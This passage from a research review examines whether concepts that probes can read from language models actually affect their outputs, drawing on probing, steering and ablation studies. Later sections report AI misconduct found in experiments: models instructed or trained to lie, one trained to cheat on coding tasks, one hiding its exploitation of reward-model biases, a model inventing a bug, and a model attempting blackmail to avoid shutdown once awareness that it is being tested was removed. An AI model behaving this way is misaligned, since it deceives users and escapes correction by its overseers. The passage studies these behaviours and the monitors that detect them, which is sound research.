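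Showing that an intervention works in a different model is a weaker control. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports informative probes in two multimodal models. Intervening on one direction had a clear effect in Chameleon-7B (33.2 percentage points) but no significant effect in BAGEL (−7.3 points, z = −1.25). The Chameleon-7B result shows that the method can work, but BAGEL might represent the same information in a way that needs a different kind of edit.

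*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that removing probe directions from models that solve puzzles had about as little effect as removing random directions, while interventions on the full state had much larger effects. The full-state result shows that the state matters and that the score can detect damage, but it doesn't show that an edit to a few directions would be large enough to reveal their role.

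Counts of null results need the same caution. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models at eight points in training. Probes could identify the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest point, but steering along the probe direction had no significant effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point. Xun calls these results "null-equivalent", but this means only that the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random edits, which doesn't rule out a small real effect. The main edit also had a fixed length, while the natural size of the activations along the probe direction grew by a factor of up to 57 with training and scale, so the edit may sometimes have been too weak. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at the other strengths tested, which makes this explanation less likely, but all the edits were made along the probe's direction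 at a single place.

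## Why a network carries concepts it is not using

If a probe recovers a concept but editing its representation has no effect, there are at least four possible explanations, each with a different prediction. The network may use that representation only for other tasks, so the same edit should have an effect on those tasks. It may hold the information for a later token, so the edit should have an effect there. It may not have learned to use the information yet, so the edit should start to have an effect later in training. Or the probe may only recover a correlate of the input, which should be about as easy to read from the input or from an untrained network.

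### One language, several tasks

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named. The J-lens showed the language's name at similar rates whatever the task. They then replaced this name with another language's name on the tokens of the question, using the same kind of edit that had replaced "spider" with "ant". The table shows the results of replacing "Spanish" with "French" for a Spanish passage.

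| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say hello in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

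Across eight passages, the model's reports and inferences changed to match the swap on nearly every trial, while its continuations and its detection of a foreign sentence hardly changed.

It would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores the language when it continues the text, because it couldn't write fluent Spanish without some information about the language. It must get this information from other representations. A minimal network with the same behavior is:

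label = language, style = language

report = label, continuation = style

Changing the label changes the report but not the continuation, although both depend on the language.

The same kind of edit clearly worked on the reports and inferences, so they serve as a positive control. But the null results have two weaknesses. First, the researchers edited the question and not the passage, so a model continuing the text could still attend to the original Spanish words. Second, the edit swaps the two languages. If the question tokens represent both Spanish and French because the passage contains both, they still represent both after the swap, and "yes" remains the right answer. Removing "French" without adding it back elsewhere would be a better test of detection.

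### Counting characters

In the line-length experiment, Sonnet had to continue a passage with line breaks in the right places, state how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number when spelled out. Gurnee and colleagues replaced every count in the forties in the J-lens with the corresponding count in the sixties at every position, including those in the passage.

On one passage, the swap changed the count the model reported from 46 to 65 and the count's first letter from F to S, but the model broke the line in the same place. Without the swap, the J-lens showed numbers at 20 positions when the model had to report the count, at more positions when it had to give the first letter, and at none when it only had to continue the passage. The results were similar across 11 passages.

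The J-lens showed no count during continuation, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange, and a null result was close to guaranteed. The more informative finding is that the model still broke its lines at about the right length. The model therefore used information that the J-lens did not reveal, which is the opposite of a decodable concept having no effect.

The wording of the question can also determine whether a label appears. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet the same text and asked it either to predict the next word or to name a grammatical property. In their examples, "past" and "adjective" appeared in the J-lens only when the model had to name the property, though its predictions had the right tense or part of speech either way. The model seems to turn information it already has into a label when the task requires one.

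### What the model can do without the J-space

If the J-space is mainly used for reports and flexible inference, removing it should damage some abilities much more than others. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by deleting the most active J-lens vectors, the same ablation that had nearly eliminated two-step reasoning.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores at or near normal, even with the ablation over the widest range of layers | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
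| Scores well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 without ablation | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, open trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translation, writing sonnets |
| Much less damage if the model wrote out its reasoning | School mathematics problems, with and without written reasoning |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without the J-space, the model can still parse and classify text but does poorly at building an abstract description of the context and using it flexibly. The mathematics result fits this conclusion, because a model that writes down its intermediate results has less need to hold them internally.

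Answer format could also explain part of the pattern. In most of the tasks where performance held up, the model chooses from given options or finds an answer in the text, while in most of the others it has to produce an answer. Trivia scores fell sharply and multiple-choice knowledge scores did not, even though trivia questions usually need only one step of recall, which the researchers elsewhere describe as automatic. The ablation spared only likely next tokens, so it could delete a word that the model was preparing to write a little later. That would hurt free writing even when the task needed no reasoning.

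On ordinary text, the ablation changed most next-token predictions much less than it changed answers to two-step questions. The exceptions often depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space, the model gave a plausible but more generic continuation.

In a more selective experiment, Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best copy J-lens vectors between tokens. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's likeliest next token changed at only 5% of positions (2% with random heads). But when they injected a concept into the prompt and later asked the model what it had detected, switching off the selected heads lowered its success rate from 54%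 to 9%. Much of the J-space content that these heads carry therefore has little effect on the next word but matters if the model is later asked about it.

### Information for later tokens

Training a network to predict the next token can also give it information that doesn't help with that prediction. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trace such features to the gradients that create them. They call a feature useless at a position if an ideal predictor of the next token could do without it. In "The author near the senators is", for example, knowing that "author" is singular hardly helps to predict "near", but the model needs this information later to choose "is".

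Training changes the weights to reduce the total prediction loss over all positions. For an activation at a given position and layer, Rofin and colleagues split the gradient of this loss into three parts:

- The *direct* part comes from the loss on the next token and passes through the activation.
- The *pre-cached* part also passes through the activation, but comes from losses on later tokens, whose predictions can draw on it through attention.
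- The *shared* part does not pass through the activation at all.

To separate the direct, pre-cached and shared parts, they compute the gradients twice, once normally and once with the path through the activation blocked. The gradient that remains with the path blocked is the shared part. Subtracting it from the normal gradient gives the direct part for the next token's loss and the pre-cached part for the later losses.

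A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it can carry a concept at positions where the concept is not used. If the weights learn to detect singular nouns because this helps at one position, they will also detect them at positions where the information is never needed.

Rofin and colleagues also trained networks without some of these gradients. *Myopic* training blocks the gradient of each prediction's loss from reaching activations at other positions, so activations are not trained to help predict later tokens. *Untied* training uses one set of weights up to a chosen position and another set after it, which prevents sharing between the two parts of the sequence.

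In one test, each sequence began with ten random tokens. The next ten came from whichever tokens had most often followed "A" in the first half. A two-layer network can solve this by marking each token that comes right after an "A", although the mark doesn't help it predict the random tokens. Networks with ordinary gradients between positions were 99–100% accurate on the first token of the second half, while myopic ones reached 76%. Probes had the most trouble recovering the mark from networks that were both myopic and untied. Restoring either kind of gradient made the mark easier to recover.

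### Othello squares that don't matter yet

Rofin and colleagues applied the same analysis to a small Othello network. They counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. Linear probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, though they also recovered the useless ones better than chance.

To find out where these representations came from, the researchers trained the network twice from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. They fitted probes to the finished network from the first run, then measured during the second run how much each part of the gradient moved the activations along the probe directions toward their final values. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's total over training. A positive number means that part of the gradient helped create the representation.

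| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For useless squares, the direct part was indistinguishable from zero. The network learned them from the other two parts, apparently more from sharing than from pre-caching. The figures cover one network, 16 central squares and every fourth move, so the exact proportions may not generalize. "Useless" also refers only to the next move. The disc on a useless square may matter a few moves later, so an edit that leaves the next prediction unchanged doesn't show that the network never uses the square.

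### Delayed effects in a language model

Retraining a large language model in this way would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues looked for delayed effects in the finished Gemma 2 2B. They set one SAE feature at a time to zero at the token where it was most active and computed

Q = (total change in predictions of later tokens) / (change in prediction of the next token)

They measured each change as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They used a window of ten tokens, so a feature that affected every prediction equally would have a Q of about 9. Typical features scored between about 0.1 and 1, so they mainly affected the next token. The feature for the article "An" scored 0.011, and the feature for class and method definitions in code scored 13,711. A researcher who checked only the next token would probably conclude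 that the code feature had no effect.

Q also becomes very large when the immediate effect is close to zero, so such a high ratio doesn't mean that the later effect was large. Rofin and colleagues excluded 1,819 of the 16,384 features (11%) because removing them had little effect on any prediction in the window. Those are better candidates for inert features, though they might matter after more than ten tokens or in other contexts.

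Delayed use doesn't explain every readable concept. In tiny language models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so these models rely heavily on pre-caching, or storing information for later tokens. Yet probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well with and without myopic training. The clearest exception among the features tested was a token's position in the story, which the models learned partly through pre-caching.

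Being able to read a future word from a network's activations isn't good evidence that the network is storing that word for later use. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from Gemma's activations. The features with the most delayed effects contributed less to these predictions than features that mainly affected the next token. Rofin and colleagues suggest that the features a model needs for its next word often also happen to carry information about later words.

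### Readable before it has an effect

A network may also carry information early in training that it will use only later. Suppose it receives x, has to output x, and computes

h = ax, output = bh

If a = 1 and b = 0, then x can be read perfectly from h, but changing h has no effect on the output. With the loss ½(output − x)², the gradient is −x² for b and 0 for a. Training therefore begins by increasing b, so the later layer starts to use h, and edits to h have a growing effect on the output.

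Xun argues for this order in the Pythia models, where probes succeeded from the start but steering along their directions rarely had a significant effect. The models' own output scores became informative much later than the probes. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 at the earliest point tested, step 1,000 of 143,000, to 0.909 at the end of training. (The AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

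Steering had a significant effect in only five of the 48 combinations of model and training point. In four of these, it pushed the answer the wrong way, always within the first 2,000 steps. The one positive effect was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. With 48 tests, about two would be significant by chance.

These results show that a concept can be read from a network without affecting its output, but they don't show that it starts to affect the output later. Steering had no significant effect in any of the six models at the end of training either. Several of the models had learned to give the right answer by then, so some representation must have come to affect the output, perhaps along another direction or elsewhere in the network. Xun's tests of two preregistered hypotheses about when steering starts to work were also inconclusive. In the two largest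 models, the typical random edit changed the answer score by 0.029 and 0.033, while no edit along a probe direction changed it by more than 0.016 in any model, so a small real effect could easily have gone unnoticed in those two.

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, did see steering begin to work partway through training. They took checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model CrystalCoder, briefly fine-tuned each to hold a conversation, and steered it toward different emotions. By ChatGPT's ratings, steering toward anger had little effect until about 68% of the way through training, then quickly became effective. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and remained harder to steer.

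The model could express anger in its answers before researchers could steer it toward anger, but this doesn't show that the steering direction had long been readable. The researchers took that direction from the main axis of variation between responses to angry and other scenarios. Before 48% of training, this axis looked like noise. It aligned strongly with the upper layers' activations only after about 68%, when steering also began to work. Readability and influence therefore developed together in this experiment, and earlier steering may have failed because the method hadn't yet found a good direction.

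The two studies also define a readable concept differently. Xun trained probes on labels, so they could find a concept even if it accounted for little of the variation in the activations. The method used by She and colleagues finds a concept only when it dominates that variation. Applying both methods to the same checkpoints, and steering along both directions, would show whether there is a real delay.

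### A correlate of the input

The explanations so far apply to concepts the network has computed, but a probe may also recover information that was already in the input. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, traces of the input can survive to the last layer even if the network doesn't use them. Much of the tense information that Ravichander and colleagues decoded came from the input, and the robot's task progress probably did too.

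This seems likely to explain at least some of Xun's early results. The probes were almost perfect after less than 1% of training, when the models' answers were still close to chance. That could happen if the prompts for the two labels differed in some simple way, which is plausible because the tasks were tightly controlled contrasts. Xun did not test an untrained network or a probe on the initial word vectors, either of which could have revealed such a difference.

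This explanation fits the J-lens experiments less well, because the J-lens isn't trained on labels and the passages stayed the same when the task changed. If the line-length counts were only a trace of the input, they should have appeared in every task, but they appeared only when the question required them. "Spanish" appeared in every task, so it could have been only a trace of the input. But swapping in another language changed the model's answers to match in reports and inferences, which rules out that explanation for those tasks.

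Myopic training is another way to distinguish a trace from something the network has learned, because it changes the gradients but not the inputs. Probes recovered the Othello board much less well from a myopic network, which suggests that the normal network had learned to compute the board. But the myopic network also played worse, so part of the difference may be due to worse learning in general.

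The comparison does not settle why the models learned parts of speech. The direct gradient contributed more than the pre-cached one, and Rofin and colleagues conclude that the models learned parts of speech mainly because they help predict the next token. But many words have one usual part of speech, so a probe could get much of the answer from the current token's identity. Testing only words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, would show how much the network adds from context.

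## Causal tests of features for truth, deception and awareness of being tested

A probe that reads only a correlate is a particular problem for safety monitoring. Researchers have trained probes to recognize falsehood and deception in a model's activations, in the hope of catching a model whose output is misleading. When such a probe reads "false", it is easy to confuse three claims:

- The model represents whether the statement is true.
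- The probe reads that representation.
- That representation affects the model's answer.

In a small network, these can come apart. It receives the truth t, which is 0 or 1, and an instruction to be honest or to lie:

h1 = t

h2 = t under the honest instruction, 1 − t under the instruction to lie

output = h2

The network represents the truth in h1, but changing h1 doesn't affect the output. On honest examples h1 and h2 are equal, so a probe trained only on honest examples could read either. If it reads h2, it gives the opposite of the truth whenever the network lies. If it reads h1, it stays correct when the network lies, but steering along its direction won't make the network honest.

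Catching a lie requires only the first two claims. The third matters to anyone who wants to correct the answer or explain it.

### Early experiments with truth directions

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) proposed using truth directions to change a model's answers. The method uses questions with labeled answers to find attention heads related to truthfulness, then shifts their activations along a direction associated with correct statements while the model runs. The experiments used the open models LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna.

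Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether such directions carry over from one kind of statement to another. To find the relevant activations in LLaMA-2, they first swapped activations between two prompts containing the statement "The city of … is in Canada", one with "Chicago" (false) and one with "Toronto" (true). Swapping activations at the end of the statement and its punctuation strongly affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE".

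They then trained probes on statements about cities, and moved the activations at those positions along the probes' directions while the model judged whether Spanish translations were correct. A score of 0 means this had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model treated false statements as true as confidently as it treats true ones, or the reverse. The table shows some results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

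| Training text | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negated statements | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negated statements | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

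Truth probes built by logistic regression and by difference of averages classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but edits along their directions had very different effects. Part of the difference may come from the size of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each edit so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe output as the average true statement. If Δ is the difference between the two averages and θ is its angle to the probe's weights, the edit has length ‖Δ‖ cos θ. This equals ‖Δ‖ for the difference of averages and is usually less for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two methods gave much closer results on the city statements.

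The direction in the last row of the table came from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance at recognizing truth in some datasets, yet adding the direction still made the model call false translations true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this worked because true translations are also more probable (the correlation is 0.95), though they regard the result as partly unexplained. Turning "FALSE" into "TRUE" therefore doesn't establish that a direction represents truth. Repeating the edit on negated translations would be a better test, because truth and probability are negatively correlated there (−0.89).

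### Truth or the answer the task requires

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, examines a similar confusion in probes for deception. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, as h1 and h2 are in the small network. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. A probe fitted to ally trials gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the required answer.

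One Gemma-2-9B model, trained by reinforcement learning, lied to the rival on every trial tested. A truth probe fitted to ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked them in almost exactly the reverse order. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still decodable, and the first probe's low score does not show that training had taught the model to hide it. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

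The prompt states the bit, so the second probe might be reading a retained copy of the input. In another version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes could read a stated bit by layer 4, but in this version they stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. This is evidence against the probe reading a simple copy, although the model in this version had only instructions to lie, and lied less reliably.

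A common way to train a deception probe is to contrast instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive. The label then describes the instruction, not whether the model lied. If each instruction appears equally often, the two labels agree in this share of cases:

agreement = ½ [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

For Llama-3.1-8B, the lying rates on rival trials were 11.8% and 68.8%, so the model's behavior agreed with the instruction 78.5% of the time. If a model always obeys, agreement is 100%, and no test on those data can show whether the probe detects the instruction or the lie. Jayabahu also replaced the model's answers with text that gave no value for the bit and so contained no lies. Probes could still identify which instruction the prompt contained.

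### Checking whether a safety probe's direction is necessary

A direction can be used to detect and steer a behavior even if the model doesn't normally use it to produce that behavior, as with the learned direction in GPT-2's MLP. In a necessity check, researchers therefore project the probe's direction out of the activations and measure whether the behavior changes as expected from the label. If a direction is thought to drive refusal, removing it should lower the refusal rate by more than the measurement uncertainty. Repeating the check after further training is useful because the model may come to rely on a different direction.

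Passing this check is informative, but a failure may mean only that the information survived the intervention. Jayabahu removed a truth direction from the deceptive models and saw no change in behavior. But a newly fitted probe still recovered the bit perfectly from the edited activations, so he calls the result "uninterpretable rather than negative". Removing up to eight directions with INLP did not fully erase the information either. At layer 32, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.6, still slightly above what probes achieved on shuffled labels, and at layer 24 it never fell below 0.91.

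The information may well matter. In his matched tests on two model families, copying the entire activation from an ally trial into a rival trial changed at least 95% of answers. But this copies everything that differs between the trials, including who is asking, so the result can't show that the truth was responsible.

In a Gemma model with instructions to lie, steering along the direction fitted to ally trials could move the share of truthful answers between 16.1% and 92.9% on rival trials where the bit was 1. Surprisingly, the direction fitted to both kinds of trial moved it only between 36.5% and 52.4%, although it is the better readout of the truth. Even the larger effect may not involve truth, because the same push on every trial might simply favor the answer "1", which is truthful when the bit is 1 and false when it is 0. Consistent with this, in versions where the truthful shares for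 both bit values had room to change, the ally direction generally raised one and lowered the other.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a test on 25 prompts for which the language model Minerva-7B suppressed the true answer in favor of a false one. A probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction at every position, over a range of layers, restored the true answer in none of the 25 cases and changed the output in only 3, about as often as removing the direction for an unrelated word. Removing the direction for the false answer restored the true answer in 11 cases.

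The comparison between 0 and 11 is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems. Removing a word's direction makes that word less likely, so the next candidate, which will sometimes be the true answer, can replace it. But removing information about whether a premise is true does not favor the true answer. The small number of changed outputs is better evidence that the direction had little influence, though a probe with 77% accuracy may have found only part of what the model represents.

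### Splitting a truth probe into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which parts of a truth probe's direction mattered, using a probe whose direction did affect the output. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly. Under this instruction, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 20, and removing its direction changed the model's answer for 18.1% of statements.

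They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. If w is the probe's vector of weights, dᵢ is a feature's direction, fᵢ is its activation, and M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", the rankings use

probe alignment = |w · dᵢ|

gradient sensitivity = average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|

Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though this is more than the roughly 0.6 expected by chance. The researchers removed sets of 16 features by subtracting each feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the activation. They then counted how many answers changed and measured how much the probe's output changed.

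| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model always answered with a valid "True" or "False", so the edits had not simply broken it. The size of the edits does not explain the difference either. The most aligned features accounted for 13.9% of the activation's length and the shared ones for only 5.7%, yet removing the shared ones changed twice as many answers.

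Tiwari and colleagues also tested "probe-only" features, which ranked high in the probe ranking but not in the gradient ranking. Removing 16 of these changed 6% of answers, compared with 13% for the shared features in the same experiment. The gap narrowed to 8.5% versus 12.2% when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

The first row of the table supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. A probe's weights don't reliably identify the features that matter, because they don't reflect how active each feature is. But intervening on the features that contribute most to the probe's readings changed nearly as many answers as removing its entire direction. The experiments also cover only one model, one layer and one SAE.

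Even the successful edits did not make the model honest. On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. Tiwari and colleagues describe the edits as controlling the output without restoring honesty. They treat the consistent direction of the changes as a sign that the features are causal.

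The contrast between 86 and 4 is partly due to the model having answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the edit, which changed about 12% of its "True" answers and 4% of its "False" ones. The model also seems not to have been lying very systematically, since following the instruction perfectly would have given 0% accuracy. If a model detects the truth and reports the opposite, weakening its evidence that statements are true should produce more "True" answers. Here the edit produced fewer, so the shared features may promote the word "True" more than they represent truth.

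### Steering toward correct answers

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares a general truth direction with directions specific to one domain. The study found both kinds in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version of INLP, added a fixed multiple of each at layer 15, and measured how much more likely correct answers were than incorrect ones. Most of the domain-specific directions improved the model's truthfulness, while the general direction reduced it. One exception was the domain-specific direction for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which reduced truthfulness even more than the general direction did.

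The paper concludes that a general direction may be enough for monitoring, but that changing behavior reliably seems to require domain-specific ones. The harmful directions fail because adding them changes the answers in the opposite way from what one would expect from their labels.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a direction for refusal could control whether a model began its reply by refusing, but a direction for correctness had no comparable effect. Pushing along the correctness direction changed only a few answers, mostly on the same few borderline questions. The effects depended on the size of the push and were similar whether it was toward or away from correctness, as one would expect from a general disturbance.

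The paper's explanation is that a model can begin any response with a refusal, so one direction is enough to trigger one, whereas a correct answer requires a particular fact. This seems right, since no single vector could supply the capital of every country. It also helps explain why Marks and Tegmark had more success. Their model only had to choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and a single direction can favor one of two words.

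Refusal provides another example of equally accurate probes with different causal effects. The original probe was fitted to activations after the model had rescaled them. A second probe, fitted to activations before rescaling, was just as accurate, but its direction had half the causal effect.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a blackmail scenario in which an AI assistant reads in a company's emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat" as the model read the emails, but also "fake" and "fictional".

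The researchers chose 28 tokens related to tests and fiction, such as "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", and removed their J-lens directions at every position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs.

The first effect follows partly from the method, since removing the J-lens directions for "fake" and "scenario" should make those words rarer whatever else it does. The blackmail result is more informative because none of the removed words concerns blackmail. It is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the edit made no difference, each of the 13 attempts would have been equally likely to occur with or without it, and all 13 would have occurred with it only about 1 time in 8,000. This calculation treats the runs as independent,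 which is somewhat optimistic with only six prompts.

These figures compare the edited model with an unedited one, so they can't separate the effect of losing test awareness from the general effect of deleting 28 directions throughout the prompt. Deleting the directions for 28 equally active but unrelated words would help separate them, as would showing that the edited model still understands the emails and answers ordinary questions normally. The sample transcripts give some support to loss of test awareness as the explanation, since the edited model treated the shutdown as real.

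The model still didn't attempt blackmail in 167 of the 180 edited runs, and often gave ethical reasons. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of the test is one cause of the good behavior but not the only one.

They also studied representations related to honesty by training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections based on ethical principles when a user interrupted a task and asked for them. The model then behaved better on uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-lens. Removing these representations largely reversed the improvement. Because they trained the model only on what it writes when asked to reflect, this is good evidence that the same representations affect its behavior when nobody asks it to reflect.

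### Readings of deception and emotion

There is less causal evidence about other alarming words in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were prominent in the J-lens readings at the start of its replies, but almost absent from those of a normal model. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing ways to cheat, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating. The readings may therefore reflect what the model had learned about cheating as well as any intention to cheat.

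A second model had learned to exploit biases in the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The J-lens showed "reward" or "bias" even on neutral prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?", where the hidden goal can hardly affect the answer. The readings are therefore useful for deciding which models to investigate, but finding "bias" on one prompt is weak evidence that the goal influenced that reply.

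In one coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, and "panic" appeared in the J-lens as the model changed course. This reading alone doesn't show that panic contributed to the decision. Sofroniew and colleagues, cited by Gurnee and colleagues, found that the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. A monitor based on such a direction could therefore react to a frightened user, and steering along it could change how the model sees the user as well as itself. To test whether the assistant's own emotion affects its decisions, researchers would have to change that emotion while leaving the user's and other characters' emotions alone.

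One related experiment did include a matched control. The researchers switched off the attention heads that best copy J-lens vectors, as in their test of injected concepts, and the model used less language about experience. The drop was about a third as large as when they removed the whole J-space. As a control, they switched off random heads in the same layers, which made almost no difference. The experiment shows that the heads that copy J-lens vectors affect how the model talks about experience, but not that any particular emotion affects its decisions.
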